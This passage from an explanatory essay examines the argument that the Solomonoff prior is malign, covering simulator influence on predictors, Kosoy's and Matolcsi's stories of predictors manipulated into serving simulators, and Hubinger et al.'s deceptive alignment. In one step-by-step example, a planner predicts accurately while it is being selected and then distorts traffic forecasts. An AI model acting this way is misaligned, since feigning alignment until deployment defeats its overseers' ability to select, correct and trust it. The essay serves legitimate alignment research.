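Simulated agents would also have trouble influencing a practical predictor, because anyone who builds one has limited time and will tend to favour fast programs. A program that computes billions of years of history before its first output bit would have very little weight in such a predictor. Civilizations that could understand a practical predictor would therefore be unable to influence it, and they would not understand the universal prior well enough to use the influence they had over it.

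A commenter on Wyeth's post observed that a limit on running time would usually exclude the intended generator too, because simulating our universe takes an extremely large amount of computation. The predictor would then have to use faster approximations, and the original comparison between hypotheses would no longer apply.

### Reasoning about a predictor without running it

One commenter on nostalgebraist's post gave the example of ten experts who advise a government. Each can guess how officials will decide whom to trust and use that guess to gain influence, without building a copy of the government and filling it with copies of the other experts. Another commenter objected that the other nine can use the same strategy, so each expert also has to predict the rest. The first replied that this makes it an ordinary game, which some players are better at than others.

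In another example, a group is trying to find the volume of a pyramid. Each person has different measurements, and everyone knows which kinds of measurement the others have. A skilled geometer doesn't need to model anyone's thoughts to work out who can find the volume. A civilization might similarly work out which kinds of universe are common, what their inhabitants tend to want and how they use predictors.

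A civilization can leave a message without knowing anything about its readers. In one commenter's example, people send a rocket carrying a plaque to the centre of their universe. Anyone who simulates that universe and looks at its centre will read the plaque. But this isn't enough to control a prediction of the camera's data, because a program that outputs the plaque's text will fail to match that data within a few bits and lose its weight.

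To keep its weight, the civilization has to predict the camera almost as well as the intended generator does, and general reasoning may not be accurate enough. If the important data contain a megabyte, or 8 million bits, and the civilization loses an extra thousandth of a bit on each one, it falls behind by 8,000 bits, far more than its 40-bit lead in the ledger. It can avoid this loss if it can simulate the street exactly or consider enough possible streets to include the right one.

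Christiano treated exact simulation as the hardest part of the computation. He accepted that if the best predictions require an exact simulation of history that takes a great deal of computation, the universal prior may be benign once it is conditioned on real data. He did not think this would protect a person or machine that only reasons about the universal prior. Such a reasoner can't tell whether a simulation is historically exact any better than the civilization can. He also expected very large universes to dominate the calculation, so a lack of computing power in small ones would make little difference.

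The commenter who gave the example of the experts accepted that, in general, a malign hypothesis must run a more efficient algorithm than the predictor that contains it. If the predictor already made the best possible use of its computing power, no agent inside it could predict better than the other hypotheses. The commenter was concerned because they thought the predictors people actually build are rarely that efficient.

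### Approximations inside approximations

Supporters of the argument often treat the civilization's approximate knowledge of the prior as if it were exact. nostalgebraist compared this to the way applied mathematicians may first solve a problem without a small complication. If the complication has size ε, the error from leaving it out often shrinks to zero as ε does. But in singular problems, the system behaves differently from the simplified version for any positive ε, no matter how small. For example, air flowing over a wing forms a thin layer at the surface, and a calculation that leaves out this layer gets the forces on the wing badly wrong.

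The universal prior might pose a unique problem because it refers to itself. A civilization inside it uses an approximate prior, which contains civilizations that use a rougher approximation, and so on. The result at the top level depends on the whole series. The errors may not be small, because no program can compute how close its estimate of the universal prior is to the true value. Neth showed that two computable approximations may never agree, so a civilization would also need to know which kind of approximation the user had chosen.

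The commenter replied that rough models often work well at the deeper levels of a self-referential problem. For example, a chess program has to model an opponent who is modeling it, and it can play well even if it treats moves far ahead as random. The commenter also pointed to reflective oracles, which Christiano had helped develop. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. If every definite answer would make itself false, the oracle answers at random.

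A third participant doubted that a message could get through despite this randomness. If a civilization looks at the oracle's prediction of its message and then does the opposite, the only consistent prediction is a coin toss. If it does whatever the oracle predicts, many predictions are consistent, and the theory doesn't determine which one the oracle will give. The first commenter replied that the oracle could still convey a lot of information, since if only two of a civilization's 2^100 possible actions were consistent, the oracle would have narrowed them down by 99 bits.

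The sceptic accepted that an oracle can sometimes narrow down actions that depend on its own answers, just as the equilibrium of a competitive game can narrow down what each player will do. Both sides said a formal model would help, but neither had one. The objection refutes the claim that a civilization could simulate someone using the exact universal prior. But whether less exact knowledge would be enough for control is still an open mathematical question.

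### Rivals, bargains and the reason to try

A civilization that knows the channel and can calculate a message may still decide that the attempt isn't worth the effort. Christiano argued that the effort would be modest, because a civilization could do the calculations once and broadcast the results through many channels.

Competition might leave each civilization with very little influence. Christiano answered that competition limits each civilization's gain but not their combined share of the weight. When few civilizations try, each can gain a lot, so more will try. The gain for each becomes small only when so many are trying that together they already control most of the predictions. This reasoning fails if the attempt would take more resources than the influence would be worth, even to a civilization with no competitors.

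Competition between simulated civilizations would not restore an accurate forecast either. Suppose two opposed civilizations each have 45 per cent of the weight, and the intended generator has the other 10 per cent. The intended generator gives the next bit an 80 per cent chance of being a 1. One civilization predicts a 1 with certainty, and the other predicts a 0 with certainty. The mixture gives a 1 a probability of 0.45 + 0 + 0.08, or 53 per cent. Neither civilization controls the forecast, but it is little better than a coin toss. In a comment that Wyeth quotes, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that users would have good reason to work out how the influences add up rather than assume that they cancel.

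Christiano expected rival civilizations to bargain. They could agree early in their histories to avoid a resource-intensive contest, put in just enough effort to keep their joint control, and use it for a compromise between their values. He acknowledged that his confidence in such agreements was a minority view. The parties live in separate universes and cannot communicate, so each has to predict what the others would accept. Wyeth notes that such predictions may be difficult for beings in computable universes, who have no oracle for the universal prior.

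Bargaining might also lead the civilizations to leave the prior alone. nostalgebraist pointed out that they may want to know which program they live in, and that manipulation uses considerable resources to make this harder for everyone. An agreement to stop would benefit them all, unless the manipulators could be confident of never becoming victims. The argument could still hold if a few civilizations broke the agreement. If one in 1,000 did so, the rival would need about 10 more bits.

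Simulated agents would also gain nothing from influencing the universal prior unless someone makes important decisions by using it or reasoning about it. One commenter on nostalgebraist's post thought the argument's real weakness was the lack of an explanation for how anyone gets access to an uncomputable prior, or why others would care about that person's decisions.

### Choosing the machine at random

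A user could choose the universal machine by tossing coins, to try to reduce what simulated agents stand to gain. Xu's suggestion of basing the choice on precise historical data has the same purpose. Users whose machines suit a civilization's universe are likely to have other things in common, so knowing their machine helps the civilization predict their data. Knowing the machine doesn't help if it was chosen independently of everything else in the user's world.

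Coin tosses are events in the user's world, so, like the historical data, they work only against civilizations that cannot run an exact simulation of it. Randomness also does not affect the other part of the anthropic update, because a civilization can still ignore data that nothing important depends on. Even if the ledger's figures already included the 20 to 30 bits that randomness might remove, removing them would still leave the rival 10 to 20 bits ahead.

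This protection would make the user's forecasts stranger. A randomly chosen machine may be as odd as Neth's "gruesome" one, and the user might face an important decision before there were enough data to correct its forecasts.

### What would defeat the argument

Most of these objections change the bit count. A late starting time, an unlikely motive, a broken agreement and a random machine might each reduce the rival's lead by tens of bits. Together they could reverse a lead of 40 bits, but would make little difference to one of 400.

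The argument would fail, whatever the other figures were, if any one of three things were shown: that no being in a computable world can learn enough about the prior's users to choose a useful message, that nobody ever relies on the prior, even by reasoning about it, or that a camera is always easier to read than anything a civilization could control. Cohen's symmetry between 0 and 1 would also defeat the argument if it prevented control, but the photon example shows that it does not.

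Inaccurate prediction could be just as damaging. The other penalties are roughly fixed, but a civilization that cannot simulate the street exactly may lose a little more weight with each picture the camera takes.

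## Predictors that conclude they are being simulated

Several of these objections depend on the universal prior being impossible to compute. They would matter much less if a predictor that only makes good guesses could go wrong in the same way, and Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, thinks it could. In a review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, she wrote that Xu attributes the problem partly to the universal prior's odd notion of simplicity. The universal prior has unlimited computing power and can model whole universes exactly. Kosoy thinks this makes the argument easier to state but creates the illusion that the universal prior causes the problem.

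Kosoy thinks a predictor is vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations, is Cartesian, and reasons well enough to estimate what kinds of civilization exist in simple universes and which of them would want to simulate it. A Cartesian predictor's hypotheses explain its own observations directly and do not treat the predictor as a physical part of the world.

Kosoy calls this kind of reasoning metacosmology. It needs only rough statistics about other universes, so a predictor could do it without simulating any of them. She therefore expects the problem to affect speed priors too. A predictor too weak for metacosmology would avoid the problem, but Kosoy considers it very dangerous to rely on that weakness, because it disappears as predictors improve.

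### The summoned being

Kosoy illustrated her diagnosis with a story in which seven wizards summon a being of godlike intelligence to repair a weakness in their universe before monsters break through it. The being arrives with no memories and a strong desire to help whoever summoned it. It soon understands the laws of this world well enough to fix the weakness.

The summoned being still wonders why it is itself rather than one of the wizards, a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. Its observations depend on who it is as well as on the laws of the world, so a theory that explains them has to answer this question.

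According to metacosmology, many simple universes contain civilizations that would simulate a world like this one and concentrate on the being everyone relies on. They would write its observations into the simplest parts of their own universe they could control, so that it would conclude it was in their simulation. The being decides that these simulators are the ones who really summoned it and prepares to do what they want. In an alternative ending, it instead forecasts how they will change the simulation. A pure predictor would more likely do this, since it has no desire to help anyone.

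A program that computes a world still needs an instruction for finding one observer in that world and turning what the observer sees into data. Kosoy calls this instruction a bridge rule, and its length in bits counts toward the total length of the hypothesis. The predictor favors the simulation hypothesis over the ordinary one because its bridge rule is shorter, even though it explains the laws of the observer's world no better.

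A commenter said that the being doesn't reason like a human, because people give more weight to what is in front of them than to abstract arguments. The commenter was confident that no metacosmological argument would persuade them to stab a family member, and suggested that an AI might similarly stop and ask for help whenever its motives conflicted. Kosoy replied that an AI that stopped for every tiny conflict would never do anything. If it tolerated small conflicts, the malign hypotheses would dominate, because a Cartesian predictor would assign them astronomically higher probability than the truth.

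The commenter also asked why a clever predictor would believe the simulators' story if a clever person like Kosoy did not. She answered that the evidence depends on one's point of view. The milkmaid has little reason to think that simulators are interested in her, while the summoned being has good reason to think so. A predictor and its users could therefore study the same world, reason equally well and still disagree about whether it was a simulation.

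### An oracle that gives in to the aliens

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, describes a similar failure in a predictor that does not use the universal prior. In his scenario, humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. A neighbouring alien civilization demands territory. People ask the oracle how likely their president is to approve of the decision ten years later if they go to war, and how likely if they give in.

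On the ordinary evidence, humanity would probably win the war, and the demands are burdensome and unjust. But the oracle reasons that a civilization could simulate an oracle at a moment like this with little computation, by simulating only its observations. If there are millions of such simulations for every real crisis, the oracle is probably in one of them.

The oracle then considers why anyone would run these simulations. One likely purpose is to influence real oracles that reason this way. The oracle estimates that the aliens' values are more common among civilizations than human values, so the simulators probably favour the aliens. Such simulators would show the president approving if humanity gave in and disapproving if it went to war. The oracle therefore predicts that giving in is more likely to lead to approval.

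The oracle doesn't need to know much about the simulators for this to happen. The figures below are invented.

| Where the oracle might be | Probability | Approval after war | Approval after giving in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A real crisis | 1% | 90% | 20% |
| A simulation by civilizations that favour the aliens | 55% | 0% | 100% |
| A simulation by civilizations that favour humans | 44% | 100% | 0% |
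| Overall forecast | | 44.9% | 55.2% |

In the story, a farmer whose planet is passing to the aliens asks the oracle why it betrayed humanity. When the oracle explains, the farmer objects that nobody would simulate a poor farmer's life in detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle replies that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed outside the one sentence it has heard. The farmer is in the same position as Kosoy's milkmaid.

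The idea of influencing an AI by making it suspect that it is in a simulation is older than either story. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called it "anthropic capture" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he listed it among the methods for controlling a powerful AI, which would try to act in ways that its possible simulators would reward. Bostrom had in mind a tool that an AI's developers might use, while in Matolcsi's story strangers in other universes use it against the developers.

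The oracle's reasoning starts from another of Bostrom's ideas, the simulation argument, which he published in 2003. He argues that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilizations like ours die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none of the survivors choose to run them, or we are almost certainly in one. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom points out that the argument does not show which of these is true, so a person can accept it without believing that they live in a simulation. The oracle must also assume that many simulations exist, that a large share of them are about oracles, and that it can estimate what the simulators want.

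The universal prior becomes relevant again if the universe is infinite. There may then be infinitely many real oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, so counting them gives no probability, but weighting each oracle by the length of its description does. Christiano argues that a civilization can gain influence from a single simulation in a place with a very short description, whereas in Matolcsi's argument it gains influence by running a great many simulations. Matolcsi therefore thinks it doesn't matter much whether life can arise in a tiny Turing machine, because the simulators could live in a universe like ours.

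### A real planet and a trillion copies

Cole Wyeth used to reject the argument, as he explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. He thought the universal prior's probabilities were correct. If they implied that it was probably in a simulation, people should conclude the same about themselves, and nobody was attacking anyone. He calls the universe of the predictor's users Predictoria and the universe of the simulators Adversaria.

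Wei Dai answered an earlier version of Wyeth's case by comparing description lengths. Suppose that both universes have the same laws of physics, P, but different starting conditions. A program that follows the real planet has a length of about

K(P) + K(start of Predictoria | P) + K(location of the planet)

where K(A | P) is the number of extra bits that a program needs to specify A if it already contains P. A program that follows one simulated copy of the planet has a length of about

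K(P) + K(start of Adversaria | P) + K(location of the copy)

As in Christiano's argument, the program does not need to describe the simulators. If a copy is about as easy to locate as the real planet, the two programs have roughly equal weight. With a trillion copies, the simulations together lead by about 40 bits. Dai acknowledged that many civilizations might never run such simulations, but thought the number of copies would more than make up for this.

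Running more copies does not increase the lead without limit. Wyeth told a commenter that a trillion simulations certainly don't give a civilization a trillion times the weight of one. The weights of all the locations in a universe add up to at most 1. A civilization can put its first simulation in the location with the shortest description, but any others have to go in locations with less weight. Dai's 40 bits are the advantage of a trillion ordinary locations over one, and a civilization that had already used its best location would gain less from the rest.

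Dai concluded that a predictor in this position should constantly expect departures from the physics it has observed. He noted that days without a departure need not count against the simulations, because simulators could end each simulation shortly after interfering with it and use the computing power to start a new one from an undisturbed copy. The simulations' combined weight would then stay the same over time.

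Wyeth expects their influence to fade eventually, because a program also has to specify when the interference happens. Few moments have short descriptions, so the interventions that the predictor gives significant weight to become rarer over time. The decline is slow. If an intervention could happen in any second, specifying a typical second takes about 25 bits in the first year and about 32 in the hundredth. Wyeth accepts that the possibility of interference from Adversaria could influence forecasts for many years, particularly around important decisions.

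### Why Wyeth changed his mind

Wyeth changed his mind after conversations with other researchers, particularly Sam Eisenstat. He had known that the universal prior does not expect to be running on a computer, but not why this mattered. The universal prior doesn't assume, as people know, that anything that makes predictions about our universe is also part of it. Its data could equally have come from the inside of a star or from a cloud of dust, so it needs extra bits to explain why they come from a robot's sensors on an inhabited planet.

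Adversaria's inhabitants would want to influence only decision makers, so their choice of target provides most of this explanation. Wyeth therefore reduces the dispute to whether describing Adversaria's physics is more or less complex than picking out a decision maker without Adversaria's help.

He is not sure which is larger, but argues that the second can't be much larger than the first. Intelligent life spreads through Adversaria, so anyone with a description of its physics can define intelligence in a few more bits. A program that models our universe could use that definition to find the decision makers here, which limits the simulators' advantage.

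Wyeth compares the predictor's reasoning to an argument for God. In that argument, someone is surprised to be a thinking being when they might have been a rock, concludes that a thinking creator must have made them, and tries to work out what the creator wants. Wyeth used to think the argument would fail under the universal prior because God is a complicated hypothesis. He now thinks the prior would give it more weight than people should, because being a thinking being is also surprising under that prior.

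Wyeth still sees many obstacles for the simulators, including the familiar problems of late starting times, limited computing power and rivals. They also have to care a great deal about other universes, which he thinks may be a philosophical mistake. Predictoria has to be computable, and preferably simple, or the simulators will need far more simulations to include it. Its inhabitants must also be able to reason about Adversaria.

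Even if the simulators overcame all these obstacles, Wyeth doesn't expect them to begin with a very large lead, and he expects their weight to shrink over time. He guesses that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice, but offers no calculation. The limit on the simulators' lead supports this guess better than the obstacles do, because several of the obstacles would each reduce the simulators' weight by only a few bits.

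### Whether the simulators' values matter

One commenter on Wyeth's post thought a step in the argument was invalid. In the commenter's view, the hypothesis that someone is simulating us is compatible with any observation, so a predictor that learned it was true would learn nothing about what the simulators want.

Wyeth answered that if only one universe like Adversaria had much weight, the universal prior would predict its values, although this might be difficult in practice. If there were many, their values might still have something in common and push forecasts in the same direction.

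The oracle's table shows how small this common tendency could be and still change the result. If the two kinds of simulator each had a probability of 49.5 per cent, they would cancel out, and the 1 per cent chance of a real crisis would make war the better choice by 0.7 percentage points. An imbalance of more than 0.7 points in favour of the aliens would reverse that. The commenter is right that the oracle can't infer anything about values from the mere fact of a simulation. But the oracle also uses its estimate of which civilizations are common, and the objection would succeed only if that estimate were almost useless.

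### Refusing to cooperate with simulators

Another commenter suggested that the real fault lies in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose given their beliefs and aims. Simulators run these simulations only because they expect to influence the agent. If the agent would ignore them, they have no reason to start, so the agent can conclude that it is probably not being simulated in this way. Similarly, someone who never pays blackmailers gives them little reason to try.

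The reply was that an agent has to base its decisions on a model of its situation, and this model comes from the same prior, so malign hypotheses would look like ordinary beliefs. For example, the model might start predicting that most of the agent's actions would have terrible results. To ignore these predictions, the agent would have to believe that its own beliefs were adversarial, and that belief would also depend on the prior.

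This reply is convincing for a predictor that only outputs probabilities, since such a predictor can't act to refuse anyone. An agent that chose its policy in advance might do better, provided the simulators could foresee that policy. But nobody in the exchange defined what it would mean for an agent to disregard a simulation, and the commenter who proposed the idea accepted that the decision theory behind it had not been formalized.

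Wyeth thought that causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, would offer some protection, because an agent that follows it acts for the universe it believes it is in and makes no bargains with others. A commenter replied that the simulators could influence those beliefs. If the agent concluded that 99.9 per cent of its copies were in simulations that rewarded obedience, it would obey while still following causal decision theory.

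Wyeth pointed out that the agent would learn the truth when the reward failed to arrive. Threats could remain credible for longer, because an agent that always obeys never finds out what happens if it disobeys. The commenter answered that by the time the agent noticed the missing reward, it might already have done something irreversible, such as handing over all its power, but later agreed that a real AI would probably not reason from a fixed prior in this way.

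### Asking about stakes

Matolcsi thinks the people in his story made their biggest mistake when they asked the oracle for probabilities. A decision about a real war affects a large part of the universe, while a decision in a simulation that takes little compute affects almost nothing. People who care about the results should therefore weight each possibility by how much their decision would affect if it were true.

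In the table, war improves the chance of approval by 70 percentage points in a real crisis, but the crisis has only a 1 per cent chance of being real, so this adds 0.7 points to the case for war. The simulations add 11 points to the case for giving in. War becomes the better choice if a decision matters more than about 16 times as much in the real crisis as in a simulation.

Matolcsi applied the same reasoning to himself. While writing his post, he thought there was a decent chance that he was in a short simulation and would see a message of thanks in the sky before it ended. Yet he would have turned down a $100 bet on seeing the message, because the winnings would be worthless if the simulation was about to end. He suggests that people should generally bet and act almost as if they lived in the real world.

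Weighting by stakes protects an oracle only if the ratio of real to simulated stakes exceeds the odds that it is being simulated. With the 40-bit lead in the invented ledger, and the simulators' values divided as before, the real decision would have to matter more than 100 billion times as much as a simulated one. Matolcsi accepts that some simulations might be very large, and that simulated beings might receive rewards in the outer universe, but he expects real decisions to matter more overall. Users would also need to tell the oracle what counts as important, and they could no longer check its answers by waiting to see what happened.

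### Predictors that are part of the world

Kosoy thinks a reliable defence probably has to give up the Cartesian assumption. She proposes infra-Bayesian physicalism. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses cannot describe the world exactly, and the physicalist version removes bridge rules from the hypotheses. Malign hypotheses remain, but Kosoy argues they lose their astronomical advantage over the true hypothesis. This would make the problem easier to handle with other methods, such as predictors that decline to answer when they are unsure.

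A commenter who debated this with her agreed that malign hypotheses would lose one of their advantages, but doubted that the problem would go away, because the simulators could still ignore unimportant data, as in the anthropic update. The other methods would also fail if malign hypotheses had more than 99.9999999 per cent of the probability, so the true hypothesis would have to be within about 30 bits of them for those methods to work.

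Kosoy replied that without bridge rules, only the laws of physics are left to explain, and she asked what a malign hypothesis could explain about those laws that the true one could not. She allowed that if metacosmology explained the exact value of a physical constant as the one simulators prefer, this would be real evidence of a simulation, and she thought a rational predictor should accept it. She also suspected that physicalist agents in the same universe must end up with the same beliefs, which would prevent disagreements like the one between the oracle and the farmer. She had neither proved this conjecture nor stated it precisely.

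The commenter preferred to start from decisions, with an agent that judges its actions by their effects on everything it values and uses induction only to predict those effects. Malign hypotheses might still dominate the agent's expectations about its own experiences, but those expectations would no longer determine its actions. The weakness would return if the agent learned its values by applying the universal prior to its observations of a human. Kosoy said her theory already does something similar, because it evaluates whole policies and does not produce expectations about the agent's own experiences.

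*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to include a predictor in its own world. Its agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, so every hypothesis describes a universe that contains the agent. The prior is still Solomonoff's, which gives more weight to simpler universes. Reflective oracles allow the hypotheses to include universes that contain other agents of the same kind. Each agent's predictions then converge to the truth, even though the agents are all learning about one another at the same time.

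These agents also treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Suppose two identical AI systems must each decide whether to cooperate, and each would gain by betraying the other whatever the other did. In classical game theory, both should betray. But an agent that expects its copy to choose as it does can cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this kind of link between agents' choices follows from the preference for simplicity, because universes in which agents resemble each other have shorter descriptions.

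This partly corrects the fault Wyeth identified, since the agents see themselves as part of a universe. But the framework is a theory of how agents learn and cooperate, and it probably doesn't remove the simulators' advantage. A hypothesis still has to produce one particular agent's actions and observations, so a universe in which that agent was easy to find would still have a shorter description. Kosoy's opponent had raised a similar doubt about reflective oracles, suggesting that a predictor using one instead of the universal prior would have the same problem.

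Kosoy thinks a Cartesian predictor might also learn to reason as a physicalist without anyone designing it to. One of its hypotheses could be an agent that sees itself as part of the physical world and tries to succeed as a hypothesis as much as possible. This agent would have to use less computing power than the predictor containing it, so it would be less efficient than a predictor built to reason this way. It might help the predictor resist the simulators, but it would also have its own goal, and Kosoy suspects it could be seriously misaligned with the user. She had not worked out a detailed example.

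## How a search for good predictors can select an inner optimizer

Kosoy's agent that tries to succeed as a hypothesis is itself the hypothesis, and its outputs are its actions. It doesn't live in a simulated universe or have to guess where someone might read bits from its world, so the case for it doesn't need most of the steps in Christiano's argument that critics have attacked. It requires only that a search over programs is powerful enough to find the agent and that the agent scores well in it.

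Christiano describes this second route in *Open question* (2018). Someone searches for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past and uses it to predict the future. The algorithm they find is a consequentialist that predicted well for its own reasons, perhaps because it realized that only good predictors survive. When conditions change, it may no longer have a reason to predict well, in which case it will output whatever serves its goals.

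Arbital's *Optimization daemons* is an early statement of the idea. It argues that optimizing a system strongly enough can turn the system into an optimizer. The LessWrong Wiki page of the same name dates the Arbital page to about 2016 and notes that Wei Dai had raised something similar before. In human evolution, the link between people's goals and reproduction became unreliable once their brains began to share ideas and their abilities grew very quickly.

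Arbital wants at least one of four conditions to hold wherever optimization takes place:

- The optimization is too weak to produce an optimizer.
- The set of possible solutions is too limited to contain one. Arbital thought this probably true of three-layer networks without loops and with fewer than a trillion neurons.
- The AI that does the optimizing understands the danger well enough to avoid creating other reasoners.
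- The AI creates only subagents that share all its goals and safety properties.

The camera's owners test millions of candidate programs and keep the best. This search involves no understanding, so they can't use the last two conditions. They would instead have to weaken the search or restrict the programs, and either change could make the predictor worse.

### What counts as an inner optimizer

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues tried to replace the word "daemon", which they thought made the process sound too human. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. The person who designed the bottle cap was an optimizer, but the cap itself isn't, because it keeps water in a bottle without running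 a search.

Under this definition, a system's behaviour doesn't determine whether it is an optimizer. Two programs could give identical forecasts of the street even if only one of them used search.

When a search selects a program that also searches, there are two optimizers, each with its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the outer one the base optimizer and the inner one the mesa-optimizer. For the camera, the outer objective is low log loss on recorded pictures. The owners choose that objective but not the inner one, which can be any objective that produced good scores during the search. The mesa-optimizer is the whole selected program, not a smaller agent inside it.

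### When a search would favour an optimizer

A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a search for a good player can succeed without finding one that plans. Chess has far too many positions to prepare for individually, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that the best chess programs of the time searched through possible moves during the game.

They express the difference with a small model. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit cuts the remaining possibilities in half. Suppose that there are N kinds of situation, each needing a completely different policy. The outer search has P bits to spend. It can use them to tune the program's responses directly, in which case it has to divide them among the N situations. It can also spend f(x) bits on building a program that supplies x bits of its own optimization in whatever situation it meets. The total for each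 situation is then

(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that the outer search settles on the x that makes this total largest. To see the effect of N, take P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², both invented. The best x is N/2, until the cost of building the program uses up the whole budget at x = 100.

| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation from the outer search | Bits from the program's own search |
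|---|---|---|
| 10 | 997.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 200 | 0 | 100 |

With 10 situations, nearly all the work happens before the program runs, but with 200 the program does all of it. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications, but it explains why varied tasks might favour programs that search.

A preference for short programs has a similar effect, even when the task doesn't vary. Suppose the task is to output a path through one long maze. A program that can solve any maze is shorter than one that lists every turn in this maze. A search that strongly favours short programs might therefore select the general maze solver, even if it tests programs only on this maze.

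Predicting people may also help produce an inner optimizer. To forecast what a woman crossing the road will do, a program has to reason about how she pursues her aim, such as catching a bus, and it might use the same machinery to pursue aims of its own.

These arguments apply better to a system that chooses actions than to one that predicts. Hubinger and colleagues mostly have in mind reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. The right output for a predictor is just the probability of the next bit, so the predictor doesn't need to find the output that leads to the best future. It might still search for an explanation of the pictures, or for the most useful calculation to do next. The arguments therefore give some reason to expect search inside a good predictor, but much less reason to expect it to search for ways to change the street.

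### Why an optimizer with another goal can predict well

The outer search compares programs by their outputs on past data, so it can't separate goals that lead to the same outputs. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that wants to reach red things does just as well. The two agents behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and a red object.

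The red-seeking agent never considers that anyone is testing it. An agent that does consider this can do well in tests even if its goal has nothing to do with the task. Suppose that the camera's owners plan to use the forecasts to control traffic lights, and that one of their candidate programs is a planner that wants the street to be empty:

1. The owners test the candidates on a year of recorded pictures.
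2. The planner works out from the pictures, or from what it knows about such tasks, that it is in a selection process.
3. Nothing it outputs can change a recorded street. Its outputs affect only whether the owners select it, and it can't empty the street unless they do.
4. It therefore predicts each picture as accurately as it can. If it is better at this than the other candidates, it wins.
5. Once its forecasts control the lights, it can predict heavy traffic so that the lights send cars elsewhere. It does this when it expects to gain more from the distortion than it would lose if the owners noticed and replaced it.

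Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and give three conditions for it. The agent must care about what happens after the search has finished adjusting it. It must know that a process is selecting it for a particular objective, and have some idea what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually. If the agents compete for selection and the search never modifies the winner, the third condition holds automatically, because the threat ends when the agent wins.

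In their illustration, an agent moves around a small grid for five rounds. The search selects for going to corner A, but the agent's goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The search can change the agent only after the first two rounds. If the agent goes to B in the first round, the search changes its goal and it never returns to B. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the remaining three. With m rounds after training, waiting gives the agent m visits to B instead of one, so waiting is better whenever m is more than 1.

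Nothing so far explains why the winner would have a goal like this rather than accuracy. One argument is that many different goals lead to good predictions during the test, and some of them will take fewer bits to describe than accuracy does. This has some force when a search favours short programs, but the number of possible goals isn't enough by itself. A program with such a goal also has to work out that predicting well serves it, and a program that simply predicts doesn't need that step.

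### The efficiency gap

The planner uses some of its computing time to decide whether to predict well, so it will lose to an ordinary program unless it is better at forecasting the street. An inner optimizer gains influence only if it predicts better, per unit of computation, than the search or predictor around it could by other means. This advantage is called the efficiency gap.

Suppose the owners' machine runs a million candidates for 1,000 steps each on every picture, a total of a billion steps. Most candidates are useless, so most of the computation is wasted. A planner that reasons well about the street for 1,000 steps could easily beat all the others, and the machine would adopt its forecasts. Now suppose the owners instead have a predictor that uses its billion steps to reason about the street as well as any algorithm could. A planner running for a small fraction of those steps could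 not improve the predictor's forecasts.

The universal prior is an extreme case of waste because it runs every program without first selecting the sensible ones. Christiano attributes its problem to "too much compute". Kosoy's agent and the ten experts advising a government both depended on a similar gap.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017) whether an ideal agent would have such a gap. Her example is an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets, or simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens might supply a working rocket that also carries robots that serve the aliens' values. Taylor found it odd that the agent should expect to learn more about rockets by thinking about aliens who think about rockets than by thinking about rockets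 directly.

To show when this could happen, she replaced the rocket with a string of bits. A hash function scrambles strings in a way that is very hard to reverse, and the design works if its hash starts with 100 zeros. Finding such a string by trial and error takes about 10^30 attempts, while checking one takes a single calculation. The first bit of the string determines whether the design is treacherous. The agent would prefer a design that is not treacherous, but it cares more that the rocket reaches Neptune.

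The aliens know working designs and send a treacherous one. The agent checks that it works and uses it, because it has no other design. If the agent could see everything the aliens know, it would ignore their message and pick an honest design. Since the agent is running the simulation, everything the aliens have calculated is already somewhere in its own computer. Taylor thought it might be possible to design a reasoner that learns every fact calculated anywhere inside it, so that the aliens would no longer know anything it didn't.

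Known methods don't achieve this. Taylor mentions logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market among many small trading programs. A trader can have information that the market's probabilities don't yet reflect, and that information affects them only through its trades. A commenter added that getting the facts out directly might take too long. If an exact method needs 2^n steps and a program nobody fully understands needs n², then for n = 100 the exact method takes about 10^30 steps and the program takes 10,000, so an agent with limited time might have to trust the program.

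Twelve days later, Taylor had changed her view somewhat. In *maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system*, she suggested that an agent that wastes nothing would still contain some inner optimizers and spend some of its resources controlling them. She pictured the agent as a tree in which each subagent gives smaller goals to its own subagents, and a goal can go wrong at any level.

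Taylor compared the problem to cancer in whales. A cancer that takes over a whale can't feed itself, and it would need defences against cancers of its own. Any animal that lives as whales do needs such defences, so cancer doesn't put whales at a particular disadvantage. Similarly, an inner optimizer that takes over an agent needs protection from optimizers inside itself. If good defences don't make an agent less efficient, the problem gives its rivals no lasting advantage.

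However, the defences could require a lot of resources. If every level of a ten-level tree uses 10 per cent more for security, and each increase applies to everything below it, the total is 1.1^10, or about 2.6 times the original, and it grows with each further level. One commenter thought that such overheads would probably be manageable in practice, but would rule out any proof that a safe agent can be as efficient as an unsafe one. Another doubted that a well-built mind would have the problem, since the brain's visual system never seems to try to take control of the rest of the brain.

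### Whether the smallest circuit can contain one

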